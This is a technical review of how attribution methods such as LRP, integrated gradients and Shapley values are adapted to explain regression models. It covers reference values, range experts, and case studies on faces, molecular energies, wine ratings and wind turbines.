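Letzgus and colleagues also tested retraining and restructuring in the benchmark that showed the failures of scaling and equal subtraction. They trained a network with 256 ReLUs and one output on each of five datasets. Three were synthetic. In "max", the target is the largest of eight numbers, in "linear" only four of eight features matter, and "friedman" is a standard nonlinear test function. The other two contain real data on diabetes progression in 442 patients and on 506 housing values in Boston. They set the reference values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the network's output for an all-zero input to its highest prediction. After standardisation, the all-zero input is the average input.

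The table gives the mean squared error relative to the clipped Shapley values, averaged over the three reference values. Random attributions again score 1.

| Dataset | Features | Scaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 8 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| linear | 8 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| friedman | 4 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| diabetes | 10 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

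Overall, restructuring had over 22% less error than scaling, and retraining had about 17% less. The improvement from restructuring ranged from about 15% on "max" to 34% on "friedman". Both methods beat scaling for every dataset and reference value, which is good evidence that changing the hidden layer helps. The improvement is modest, though. The errors are squared, so a 22% reduction means the typical error in an attribution shrank by only about 12%. For the highest reference value on the Boston data, the restructured explanations still had 61% of the error of random ones.

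Letzgus and colleagues recommend restructuring where the architecture allows it, partly because it performed best. Its lead over retraining comes almost entirely from the Boston data. Without that dataset, both methods average an error of 0.25, and retraining was ahead in 6 of the 15 combinations of dataset and reference value. The better arguments for restructuring are that it needs no training and can't alter the model.

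Shapley values are a debatable standard for judging LRP. Higgs and colleagues argue that no single true explanation exists, and they built a separate reference for each family of methods from the equations of their chaotic system. Except for α1β0, attribution sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the method's own family. LRP belongs to a different family from IG and Shapley values, and correlations across those two families were only 0.19 to 0.33. Some of the benchmark error therefore probably arises because LRP and Shapley values address different questions, both legitimate. Clipping adds to the problem, particularly on the "linear" dataset, where an explanation could lose points for failing to reproduce interactions that come only from the clipping.

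The benchmark also leaves out the cases where restructuring would be most useful. With 13 features, a user can simply calculate the Shapley values. LRP is attractive for networks with thousands of inputs, where comparing its results with Shapley values is impossible. Flooding may also do worse in large networks, since Letzgus and colleagues found that its advantage over scaling grew when they used only 20 hidden neurons. Their explanation is that a bigger network can spread one coarse effect over many neurons, each with a small activation, and flooding then treats it as many fine effects.

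Finally, the limits of clipping mean that the benchmark contains no case where the reference value is above the prediction.

### Estimating age from faces

Letzgus and colleagues then tried restructuring on a large network that estimates age from a photograph. Their dataset contained about 20,000 pictures of faces, with younger people overrepresented. They extracted features from each picture with VGG-16, an image network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. They then added a layer of 256 ReLUs and a linear output, the structure that flooding requires. They considered retraining too slow for a network of this size. They used reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years and, for comparison, trained a classifier to tell whether a person was over 50.

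The published results are heat maps for three people, aged 1, 50 and 96, relative to each of the three reference values. The attributions in each map add up to roughly the predicted age minus the reference value, so they are strongly positive all over the 96-year-old's face relative to age 10 and strongly negative all over the baby's relative to age 80. This confirms that the totals are right, but simple scaling would also have given the right totals.

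Where the attributions fall matters more. For the 96-year-old, the explanation relative to age 80 was concentrated around the eyes, while the one relative to age 10 covered all the facial features. A later experiment in *XpertAI* supports this finding. For the people with predicted ages above 77, Letzgus and colleagues replaced the area around the eyes with that of an average face from the dataset, which looked younger. The predicted age consistently fell.

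The other conclusions each rest on one picture. The 50-year-old's map relative to age 40 showed no strong attributions, and Letzgus and colleagues infer that the model found nothing unusual about this face for its age group. But the attributions add up to only about 10 years, and spread over 40,000 pixels they could look faint for almost any face. In the baby's picture, the area around the hat became more important as the reference age rose. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the model associated the hat with greater age because it resembled white hair. This is a reasonable guess, and the obvious test is to edit out the hat and see whether the prediction changes.

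The reference value is above the predicted age in all of the baby's maps, so the flooding rule would need a negative t. That would make a_j − ã_j the same for every neuron, and a neuron's contribution would no longer depend on how active it was. Letzgus and colleagues changed the rule for these cases. Neurons with negative weights keep the cap t, while the reference activation of a neuron with a positive weight becomes a_j + t/4. They say this asymmetry lets them explore activation patterns associated with higher ages, but they don't derive the factor of a quarter. If the predictions were close to the true ages, four of the nine maps used this modified rule, which wasn't tested in the benchmark.

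The comparison with the classifier is also slightly uneven, because the classifier's boundary was at 50 and none of the reference values was. Letzgus and colleagues conclude that the classifier's explanations can't convey such fine detail, but classifiers with boundaries at 10, 40 and 80 would have made it easier to tell how much of the difference came from classification and how much from the choice of threshold.

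### Newer architectures and later practice

Many newer networks don't end in a ReLU layer followed by a linear one. Transformers, which underlie today's language models and many recent forecasting models, also contain layers that multiply activations together and layers that normalise them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP needs additional propagation rules for both. These rules let LRP run on a transformer, but they don't supply a reference value. Flooding assumes that activations are never negative, but normalised activations usually include negative values. One way round this would be to train a small ReLU layer and a linear output on top of the transformer, as Letzgus and colleagues did with VGG-16. Retraining would also remain possible, but would take more computation for larger models.

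*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same LRP formula to a transformer whether the output is a regression model's predicted mean or a classifier's logit. This fast version of LRP multiplies each input by a modified gradient. Subtracting the reference value ỹ from the prediction wouldn't change the attributions, because a constant has no gradient. The method then averages their absolute values to rank the inputs. That may be enough for ranking, but the result can't explain why one forecast is above a particular level.

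Brain-age research also still describes LRP results as if the model were a classifier. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* applies LRP to two convolutional networks and describes the highlighted areas as supporting or opposing the model's "output decision". If the model estimates an age of 70, that description is incomplete without a second age for comparison. Hofmann and colleagues had provided one by setting the bias term to a fixed value.

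In the geosciences, Higgs and colleagues review regression studies that used LRP to explain predictions of radar images, air pollution, river flow and sea ice movement. They classify LRP as a method whose reference value is set by its propagation rule rather than chosen separately for each explanation. This description is accurate for standard LRP, and it suggests that restructuring hasn't become normal practice in the field. Letzgus and colleagues published code for flooding and restructuring that works with existing LRP tools, so lack of software is not the obstacle. The code's GitHub repository has 27 stars and four forks, which suggests a small audience.

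Their later work also moved towards other solutions. For models of a wind turbine's power output, *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models* (2023) sets the reference value through the baseline input of the Shapley value. To check a model's overall behaviour, it recommends setting every feature in the baseline to its minimum, which corresponds to little or no wind and therefore zero power. This is simpler than changing the network and works well for a model with few inputs. Letzgus (2024), in *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression*, presents *XpertAI* as a broader framework that extends retraining and restructuring. The experiments in *XpertAI* compare its range experts with unmodified LRP and IG but not with either earlier method, so they don't show whether the extension gives better explanations than restructuring.

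## What measurement units require of an explanation

An explanation has to account for the difference between a prediction and a reference value, such as the 100 dollars between a predicted auction price of 1,100 dollars and a reference value of 1,000. Many users of regression models also want to know how many of those dollars each feature contributed. Classifier explanations rarely need to include such amounts, so a method that works well for classifiers can still fail when the output is a price.

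### When a ranking is enough

A classifier's score has no familiar unit, so an attribution of 1.6 out of a score of 2 means little, even to an expert. Letzgus and colleagues observe that people therefore mostly use such attributions as pictures, or reduce them to a list of the most important features. This is often enough. Someone who suspects that a bird classifier relies on the background only has to check whether the large attributions fall there.

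A ranking can also stay the same when the amounts change. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives separate Shapley values for a classifier's log-odds, its probability and its final decision. Suppose the log-odds are a sum of one effect per feature, and the explanation uses a single baseline input. Converting log-odds to probabilities then changes the Shapley values but not their order from most positive to most negative. Of any two features, the one with the larger effect on the log-odds also adds more to the probability, whichever other features are already present. In this case, the choice between log-odds and probabilities matters only to users who want the amounts.

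Regression outputs often come in everyday units. If a house-price model attributes 30,000 dollars to a new kitchen, the owner can compare that with a builder's quote, and a wind-farm operator can do the same with kilowatts of lost output. The attribution describes the model's behaviour, not the buyers', so the comparison is only as good as the model. Letzgus and colleagues also mention estimating how much energy a chemical reaction might move from one part of a system to another.

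### Amounts that add up

These uses depend on completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when people use a network's score as a number, for example to set insurance premiums. If a premium is 200 dollars above average and the attributions add up to only 150, the customer can't tell what the other 50 dollars are for. Letzgus and colleagues therefore strongly prefer the Shapley value, IG and LRP to sensitivity analysis and feature selection, which lack this property.

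Sensitivity scores measure the change in output per unit of input, so they aren't amounts of output. Suppose a model values houses at 2,000 dollars per square metre plus 10,000 dollars per bathroom. A house with 120 square metres and two bathrooms is then worth 50,000 dollars more than one with 100 square metres and one bathroom. The extra area accounts for 40,000 dollars of this and the extra bathroom for 10,000. The sensitivities are 2,000 dollars per square metre and 10,000 dollars per bathroom, and adding them makes no sense because their units differ. Multiplying both numbers by the same factor can make them add up to 50,000, but the results would not be the amounts that area and bathrooms contribute.

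| Scores | Area | Bathrooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Rescaled sensitivities, area in square metres | 8,333 | 41,667 | 50,000 |
| Rescaled sensitivities, area in square feet | 912 | 49,088 | 50,000 |

The last two rows describe the same model and the same houses, with only the unit of area changed. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists invariance to such changes as a desirable property of an attribution method. Letzgus and colleagues note that any method can formally satisfy completeness if its scores are rescaled, but that the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect what each feature contributed.

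Feature selection gives no amounts to rescale. *RISE* (Qu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains networks that predict molecular properties from the positions of atoms. It shrinks a radius around each atom to limit the connections, while still reproducing the prediction as closely as possible. In ethane, it chose 1.532 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for a carbon atom and 1.171 for a hydrogen atom, just enough to keep the chemical bonds and drop all other connections. A chemist can see from this that the network relies on the bonds, but not how much energy each bond accounts for.

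### Models trained on log prices

Completeness holds only on the scale that the method explains. House prices are skewed by a few very expensive houses, so analysts often train a model to predict the logarithm of the price. Suppose the model starts from a typical price of 200,000 dollars, a large garden adds 0.3 to the log price, and a busy road subtracts 0.1. The predicted price is 200,000 × e^0.2, or about 244,281 dollars, which leaves an increase of 44,281 dollars to explain.

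Converting each effect into dollars separately gives the wrong total. It gives 200,000 × (e^0.3 − 1) = 69,972 for the garden and 200,000 × (e^(−0.1) − 1) = −19,033 for the road, which add up to 50,939, over 6,600 dollars too much. The total is wrong because effects on a log price multiply the price. The road lowers the price by 9.5%, which is 19,033 dollars for a house without the garden but 25,691 for a house with it. The garden adds 69,972 dollars without the road and 63,313 with it. Shapley values of the dollar output average over the two orders in which the features can be added, so they have the right total.

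| Method | Garden | Road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each effect converted separately | 69,972 | −19,033 | 50,939 |
| The same amounts, rescaled | 60,825 | −16,545 | 44,281 |
| Shapley values of the dollar output | 66,642 | −22,362 | 44,281 |
| IG of the dollar output | 66,421 | −22,140 | 44,281 |

Some rows are a dollar off because of rounding. The last row assumes that the log price is linear in both features. IG then divides the 44,281 dollars in the ratio of 0.3 to −0.1, so rescaling the original log effects gives exactly the same split. Rescaling is justified only when there is a reason to trust the proportions, which is true here for the log effects but not for the converted amounts.

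Each separately converted amount is the change in price if only that feature differed from the typical house, but the amounts don't add up to the total change. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) develops a version of the Shapley value in which contributions add up only after a transformation, which the method estimates along with them. If the transformation of a price change v is log(1 + v/200,000), the contributions for this house are exactly 69,972 and −19,033. A user who accepts percentages doesn't need dollar amounts, since the garden multiplies the price by 1.35 and the road by 0.905, and multiplying the typical price by both factors gives the prediction.

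Letzgus and colleagues discourage nonlinear transformations of the target when its unit matters. They accept training on standardised targets, because the user can rescale the model to the original unit afterwards. For Shapley values and IG, their advice is stricter than necessary. Both methods work on any suitable function, so a user who trained a model on log price can add an exponential to it and explain the dollar output, as in the table. The advice matters more for LRP. A final exponential doesn't affect how LRP divides relevance among the neurons below, so LRP would split the dollars in the same proportions as the log price.

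Software may also explain predictions on the log scale without the user noticing. DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, documentation for a commercial machine learning platform, warns that SHAP values for most binary classifiers add up before the conversion to a probability. The same applies to regression models that use a logarithm to handle a skewed target.

Even a complete explanation in dollars may explain the wrong amount. Wheeler (2021), in *Transforming predicted variables in regression*, points out that converting a predicted log price back to dollars estimates the median price and underestimates the mean. If actual log prices are normally distributed around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean price is e^0.125, or about 1.13, times the median. For this house, the mean would be about 276,800 dollars. Someone forecasting revenue needs the mean, so they would have to multiply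 both the prediction and its attributions by 1.13.

### Outputs without a natural zero

Taking logarithms also removes the natural zero. A price of zero is the same in dollars and cents, but a log price of zero means one dollar or one cent, depending on the unit. The log price of the house is about 12.4 in dollars and 17.0 in cents. A method that explains the whole output would have to divide a different total in each unit, although the difference from the typical house is 0.2 in both.

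Temperature has the same problem. A forecast of 20 °C is also a forecast of 68 °F, and zero doesn't mean an absence of heat on either scale. The forecast is 10 °C above a reference value of 10 °C, which is the same difference as 18 °F above 50 °F. Asking why a prediction is above zero is meaningful for a price or an age, even if few people ask it, but for a temperature in Celsius the answer depends on a convention about where zero is.

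Reward models often have no fixed zero at all. These models score a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Many of them learn only from comparisons, in which people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. The standard Bradley–Terry objective models the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ as

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, explain that adding any amount c(x) to all the scores for a prompt leaves every comparison between its responses unchanged. The training data therefore can't determine whether a response should score 3 or 103, and attributions that add up to 3 divide a partly arbitrary total.

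Explaining the difference between two responses' scores avoids this, because c(x) cancels. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) takes this approach for the internal components of two reward models. The average gap between the better and the worse response on helpfulness was 6.4 points in one model and 0.08 in the other. Both models picked the preferred response about 94% of the time on diagnostic examples, so the size of a gap can only be interpreted relative to the model's own scale.

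Nadaf's experiments also show that contributions can add up to the correct total without predicting what happens when a component changes. The method splits a score exactly into contributions from the network's components. Nadaf then swapped each component's activations between the two responses and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between contributions and measured effects averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network may compensate for the change. Swapping the activations of a component credited with 2 points may therefore make little difference to the score.

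The arbitrary part of a reward score can still be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the selected responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When the researchers subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 for the three models trained on comparisons, so their scores evidently contained useful information about prompts that the training objective did not require. An explanation of why a response outscored responses to other prompts should therefore keep this part of the score and use a response to a different prompt as its reference.

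### Energies of atoms and bonds

Chemists also have to choose a zero for energy, but they have good candidates. Letzgus and colleagues trained SchNet, a neural network for molecules, to predict the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. Zero then means that nothing holds the atoms together. They explained the predictions with a version of LRP for graphs. It assigns relevance to walks, the paths along which the network passes information between atoms, and adds up the relevance of the walks for each atom and bond.

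Chemists expect bonds to account for most of this energy, and double and triple bonds to account for more than single ones. Letzgus and colleagues tested both expectations on 100 random molecules from QM9, a standard dataset of small molecules. They compared the original network, which had a reference value of zero, with one they retrained relative to the mean energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds.

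The atoms received the largest contributions with the zero reference. The mean-energy reference reduced these and made the bonds stand out more clearly. Both networks attributed more energy to bonds of higher order, so the unmodified method was also correct on this point. The difference between the references was easier to see in the heat maps for paracetamol, where the zero-reference map hardly distinguished between bonds of different strengths. The mean-energy map highlighted the double bond and the aromatic ring and gave little relevance to single bonds.

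That doesn't mean the single bonds are weak, because the reference value already includes the energy of typical single-bonded molecules and the explanation mainly shows the energy beyond it. A chemist therefore couldn't compare these amounts directly with the measured energy needed to break a bond. Letzgus and colleagues also plotted the average contributions in arbitrary units. Their results support the order of the bonds but don't test the amounts in electronvolts, which are the main reason to keep the unit.

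In a second experiment, the carbon–oxygen bond in one molecule was stretched by 0.4 ångströms. Both networks correctly predicted that the stretched molecule would take less energy to separate. In the mean-energy network, relevance around the stretched bond fell sharply and became negative. The zero-reference maps before and after stretching looked almost identical.

Letzgus and colleagues attribute this contrast to the reference value, but part of it may come from retraining. For this stretched bond, the network used with the zero reference predicted a change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained network predicted 2.46, so the second explanation had to account for a change about 70% larger. The gap between the two predictions is roughly 60 times either network's average error on ordinary molecules. QM9 contains only molecules in their relaxed shape, so neither network had learned from stretched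 ones. Explaining a single network with both reference values would separate the effect of the reference value from that of retraining.

Subtracting one network's predictions for two shapes of the same molecule also cancels the reference value. If the zero-reference network's explanations are complete, subtracting its two maps would show how the 1.45 electronvolt difference is distributed among the atoms, even if that difference is too small to see next to the atoms' large contributions.

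### Checking the amounts against physics

In *Peering inside the black box*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024) applied the same version of LRP to networks that simulate fluids and a protein in simplified form. In water, pairs of molecules about 3 ångströms apart had a stabilising effect. Groups of three also mattered in water but hardly mattered in methane. An independent check supports this, since a model with only pair interactions reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles between water molecules wrong. Two network designs also gave similar explanations. However, the researchers normalised the relevance for each model, so the comparison tests signs and patterns but not amounts of energy.

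In *Beyond Scaling*, Hattori, Nakano and colleagues (2025) compared the energies a model assigned to bonds with measured values. They used Allegro, a network that computes a molecule's energy as a sum over pairs of nearby atoms, so the pair energies account for the whole prediction. They set the energy of isolated atoms to zero to remove offsets that depend on the settings of the quantum-chemical calculation. Although the network learned only from total energies and forces, its average energies for bonds between hydrogen and carbon, nitrogen or oxygen agreed well with the measured energies needed to break those bonds (bond dissociation energies). The differences between its energies for single, double and triple bonds were also about right. Energies for the same type of bond varied by roughly 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, probably because the surrounding atoms differed.

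Two of the same researchers, Shimamura and Nomura (2026), later found in *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms* that such agreement depends on the standard of comparison. They gave Allegro an additional energy term for each atom and compared the result with Interacting Quantum Atoms, a computationally demanding quantum-chemical method that divides a molecule's energy into amounts within atoms and amounts between them. Trained only on total energies and forces, the network had an average error of 0.96 electronvolts for a whole molecule but 12.3 for a single atom. In one molecule, it assigned −4.9, −5.0 and −3.3 electronvolts to two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, whereas the reference values were 5.7, 16.9 and 5.8. These errors largely cancelled out in the total, so checking the total's accuracy or the explanation's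 completeness could not have revealed them.

The two findings are compatible because a total energy can be divided into parts in more than one way. In the same molecule, the reference method assigns −13.8 and −19.4 electronvolts to two carbon–nitrogen pairs, although breaking even a triple bond between these elements takes only about 9 electronvolts. The large positive energies within the atoms account for the difference. Hattori and colleagues' network has no separate energies for atoms, so its pair energies can resemble dissociation energies but could not match this reference.

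Users who need a particular division of the energy can train the network to produce it. When Shimamura and Nomura added the reference energies of the atoms to the training data, the average error per atom fell from 12.3 to 0.22 electronvolts, with almost no loss of accuracy on forces. The pair energies also improved, reaching a correlation of 0.93 with their reference values, although those values were not in the training data. They were still off by about 2.1 electronvolts on average. The largest errors were for pairs of oxygen atoms, where the network mostly predicted attraction but the reference method gave repulsion.

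## How one predicted number hides several strategies

A regression model combines everything it has learned about an input into one output, which Letzgus and colleagues therefore call highly aggregated. This can hide both errors and real effects. In the molecules that Shimamura and Nomura studied, large errors for individual atoms cancelled out in the total energy. Coarse effects, which separate low values from high ones, usually account for most of a standard attribution and can hide fine effects, which matter only within part of the range.

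Higgs and colleagues review a climate science example in which Mamalakis and co-workers trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. Using a baseline of zero meant asking why the network predicted 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C. The attributions covered broad areas of the tropics and subtropics, in line with the physics of sunlight and greenhouse gases. Using the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline meant asking why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and the attributions then highlighted land areas and mid-latitude oceans. The zero-baseline attributions also included this warming, but it was hard to see because it made up only about one of the fifteen degrees.

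Mamalakis and co-workers separated the effects by changing the baseline. XpertAI, the framework by Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, splits the output instead.

### Range experts

A range expert is an added output unit that carries only the part of a prediction lying in one interval of values. If the intervals start at zero and have width τ, the m-th range expert is

z_m(x) = min( max( f(x) − (m − 1)τ, 0 ), τ ).

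For a prediction of y = 60 and a width of 25, the experts for 0–25 and 25–50 each output 25, the expert for 50–75 outputs 10, and any higher expert outputs 0. Together they give back the 60. The user's question becomes a weighted sum of the experts,

q = Σ w_m z_m,

and its explanation is the same weighted sum of the experts' attributions. "Why above 0?" gives every expert a weight of 1. "Why above 50?" gives the first two experts a weight of 0 and leaves 10 to explain.

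The table shows how this could work for a wine with a predicted rating of 60 out of 100. The attributions are invented.

| Feature | Expert for 0–25 | Expert for 25–50 | Expert for 50–75 | Standard attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Region | 2 | 7 | 13 | 22 |
| Acidity | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 10 | 60 |

Price contributes nothing above 50, where the rating depends on the region instead. Acidity has an effect in every range, and its total is small only because the effects partly cancel. These differences don't appear in the last column, where price looks like the main reason for the rating and acidity looks irrelevant.

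Letzgus, Müller and Montavon prove that the attributions for any question add up to q, provided that the attribution method is complete for each range expert. Writing R_i(z_m) for feature i's attribution from expert m, the proof is one line:

Σ_i Σ_m w_m R_i(z_m) = Σ_m w_m Σ_i R_i(z_m) = Σ_m w_m z_m = q.

They also show that a feature with no credit from any expert gets no credit for any question.

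To explain why a prediction exceeds a reference value, the user needs a baseline whose output is no higher than that value. IG and the Shapley value divide the change from the baseline, so an expert's attributions add up to z_m(x) − z_m(x′). If the prediction is 60 and the baseline's output is 40, the three experts start at 25, 15 and 0, and their attributions add up to 0, 10 and 10. The total for "why above 50?" is still the correct 10, but the total for "why above 25?" is 20 when it should be 35. For the opposite question, such as "why 60 and not 75?", the baseline's output must be at least 75.

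A reference value inside an interval causes a different problem. For "why above 40?", a weight of 0.4 on the middle expert gives the correct total of 20, but using it assumes that the features' shares are constant between 25 and 50. This is the scaling correction applied to a smaller range of outputs. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon avoided this problem in their experiments by giving every interval a weight of either 0 or 1, so they could only use reference values at the boundaries between intervals.

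### Why LRP needs a second network

Creating a range expert for IG takes no training. The clipped output has the same gradient as f while f is inside the expert's interval, and a gradient of zero elsewhere. IG for a range expert therefore follows the usual path from the baseline to the input but adds up the gradient only where the output lies in that interval. Shapley values can also be computed directly from the clipped output, as in the auction.

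IG and the Shapley value are both linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of functions equal the sum of their attributions. If the baseline stays the same, the range experts' attributions must therefore add up to the standard attribution, as they do in the table. With these methods, range experts split the standard attribution into parts but can't correct it if the baseline was unsuitable.

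Clipping the output doesn't change the proportions in which LRP divides it among the hidden neurons. In the wine example, LRP would divide the top expert's 10 points in the same proportions as the standard attribution, giving 5.8 to price, 3.7 to region and 0.5 to acidity. Price would still seem to be the main reason for a rating above 50.

Letzgus, Müller and Montavon therefore train a surrogate, a small network that takes the original network's hidden activations and predicts the range experts' outputs. If the hidden neurons already separate the ranges well, a linear layer without a bias is enough. Otherwise, they copy the top layers of the original network and train them further at a low learning rate, which keeps the result close to the original. They can also add ReLUs that hold each expert's output constant outside its interval.

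Like a retrained network, the surrogate may rely on different neurons from the original. The completeness result is also weaker because it now applies to the surrogate's outputs. If the surrogate's top expert outputs 9 when the clipped prediction is 10, the attributions will add up to 9 at best.

### Digits and faces

The first case study turned pictures of handwritten digits into a regression task. The kind of digit changed at one third and two thirds of the output range, and the target also varied within each third. The kind of digit was therefore a coarse effect, with finer effects to find within each kind.

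To test whether the range experts had separated these effects, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon subtracted the lower experts' attributions from the standard explanations of pictures with high outputs. They then set pixels to zero, starting with those with the highest remaining attributions. If the subtraction had removed the evidence for lower values, the output should fall to about the chosen reference value and stay there for a while. It did so for reference values throughout the range. These plateaus didn't cluster around one third and two thirds, which suggests that the experts had learned more than how to tell the digits apart.

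The second study used a network that estimates age from a photograph, with the same design as in the earlier experiment on faces. The standard explanation combined all the age ranges and did not show that the mouth region's contribution changed sign between them. For the oldest faces, the mouth lowered the estimated age.

The choice of LRP rule makes this sign less certain. The study used the α1β0 rule in the network's convolutional layers, which process the image before the final layers estimate the age. Higgs and colleagues explain that this rule suits classifiers, where the aim is to find evidence for the predicted class, but that it ignores the difference between supporting and opposing evidence, which often has a physical meaning in regression. Negative relevance at the mouth can therefore only have come from the final layers, and the rule discarded any opposing evidence within the convolutional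 layers.

Letzgus, Müller and Montavon checked the finding without LRP by repeating their replacement test on the oldest faces, this time with the average face's mouth. The predicted age rose for many of these faces, whereas replacing the eyes had consistently lowered it. A pasted mouth may create unnatural edges, but edges alone would not obviously explain why the average face's eyes and mouth had opposite effects. This is good evidence of a sign change for many of the faces, though not all.

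### Good and excellent wines

The wine study used about 1,700 Spanish red wines, each with a rating averaged over many tasters. A small network predicted the rating from features including price, year, grape, region, body and acidity. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon defined good wines as the top 10% of the model's outputs and excellent wines as the top 1.5%, and divided the ratings among three range experts.

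Standard IG ranked price first for excellent wines, although price hardly separates them from good ones. With range experts, price came first only in the lowest range, and it mattered much less even when the researchers compared excellent wines with average ones. They advise shoppers not to buy too cheaply if they want a decent wine, and to ask a wine seller if they want an excellent one.

This advice assumes that the model is accurate at the top of the range. The network explained about 70% of the variance in ratings overall, but it could have done so by separating poor wines from decent ones while ranking the best almost at random. The range experts show which features the model uses to distinguish good wines from excellent ones. Determining whether tasters use the same features would also require knowing the model's accuracy among the top wines alone.

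### Wind turbines with known losses

The wind-turbine study is the most informative of the four because the researchers knew the correct attribution in advance. A turbine loses power when it doesn't face the wind directly, and engineers call the angle between the turbine's direction and the wind's yaw misalignment. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon took two years of data from a 2-megawatt turbine, about 50,000 ten-minute averages, and added random misalignments of up to 15 degrees. They multiplied the measured output by cos³(Δ), where Δ is the misalignment, whenever the wind was too slow for the turbine to reach full power. A misalignment of 5 degrees reduces the output by about 1%, and one of 15 degrees reduces it by almost 10%.

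The researchers trained a network on the altered data and compared its attributions for misalignment with the losses they had added. Unmodified LRP systematically overestimated the losses, which they blame on effects from wind conditions other than those the turbine was operating in at the time. LRP with three range experts, spread over the turbine's operating regions, came much closer on average. This is a practical improvement, because an operator needs an accurate figure in kilowatts to decide whether to send a technician.

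Letzgus and Müller had already found a simpler solution for Shapley values in *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*. Using data from the same wind farm, they tried three baselines on a network with artificial misalignment. A baseline of zeros and the average of the training data both gave the wrong amounts. The third used zero misalignment and the typical air density and turbulence for the current wind speed, and its attributions were clearly the closest to the true losses.

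A simplified calculation shows how a baseline of zeros can fail. Suppose a turbine would produce 1,000 kilowatts at the current wind speed, but a misalignment of 15 degrees reduces this to 901. If the baseline has no wind and no misalignment, adding the misalignment first changes nothing because there is no power to lose. Adding it after the wind reduces output by 99 kilowatts. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so it attributes a loss of only about 49 kilowatts to the misalignment. If the baseline has the current wind speed instead, the misalignment is the only difference and is assigned the full loss of 99 kilowatts.

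Range experts can't correct this error because they only split the Shapley value into parts, which would still add up to 49 kilowatts. Range experts helped with LRP, which has no baseline input for the user to change and whose error was in the opposite direction. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon did not compare LRP with range experts to Shapley values with a matched baseline. For a model with four inputs, the matched baseline is easier to use.

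The earlier work also shows how a turbine's output alone can mislead an operator looking for faults. In one February reading, the turbine produced about 40 kilowatts more than the model expected under average conditions at that wind speed. It was significantly misaligned, but favourable air conditions more than made up for the loss. In a September reading, it produced about 100 kilowatts less than expected because conditions were unfavourable, not because of a significant misalignment.

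### How much the explanations improved

Letzgus, Müller and Montavon also measured faithfulness on five datasets with the area between the curves (ABC). This score is higher when removing features in order of attribution changes the output faster. They trained three range experts for each dataset and tested on inputs with outputs in the top range. The table gives the improvement over the same attribution method without range experts.

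| Dataset | LRP | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | +50.7% | +7.2% |
| Wine | +19.8% | +10.6% |
| Friedman (a synthetic function) | +12.6% | +1.9% |
| California housing | +2.5% | +9.7% |
| Diabetes | +3.8% | +4.4% |

The scores improved in all ten comparisons. The average gain was about 18% for LRP and 7% for IG, but much of that gap comes from the digits dataset. Without it, the averages are about 10% and 7%, and IG gained more than LRP on two of the remaining four datasets.

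Letzgus, Müller and Montavon attribute LRP's larger gains to IG already having a reference value. Their unmodified IG used the average input as its baseline, so it explained each prediction relative to the prediction for that input. Unmodified LRP had no way to set a baseline and explained the whole output. Range experts therefore gave LRP its first reference value but only refined the one IG had.

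This explanation fits the digit results well. It also implies that some classifier methods transfer to regression better than others. A method that lets the user choose a sensible baseline can avoid much of the loss without any new technique. Even LRP lost little on the housing and diabetes data, where adding range experts improved its score by less than 4%. Its loss was large on the digits, where the model has to recognise different objects in different parts of the output range.

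Further experiments on the digits varied the number of experts. The scores below come from a version of the test that removes features only within one expert's range.

| Range experts | LRP alone | LRP with experts | IG alone | IG with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.36 |

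The advantage of LRP with experts over unmodified LRP grew from 40% with three experts to about 60% with six or nine. Scores also rose for the methods without experts, so part of the increase in scores comes from how the test normalises them. For IG, the gain with six experts was 0.01, no larger than the variation between runs.

IG alone scored far higher than LRP with range experts in every row (0.93 against 0.56 in the first). Somebody explaining this network with LRP would have gained more by switching to IG than by training a surrogate. The comparison may favour IG somewhat, because both IG and the test measure how the output changes as features move towards a baseline.

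### Choosing the ranges and trusting the scores

Range experts work best when every distinct part of the output range has at least one. Sometimes a user knows where the parts are, as with the operating regions of a turbine. If not, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon suggest plotting the activations of hidden neurons against the output and looking for output values where the pattern changes. On the digits, the method isn't very sensitive to where the range is divided. Five equal intervals helped even though their boundaries didn't match the changes of digit. Choosing the number of experts automatically remains future work.

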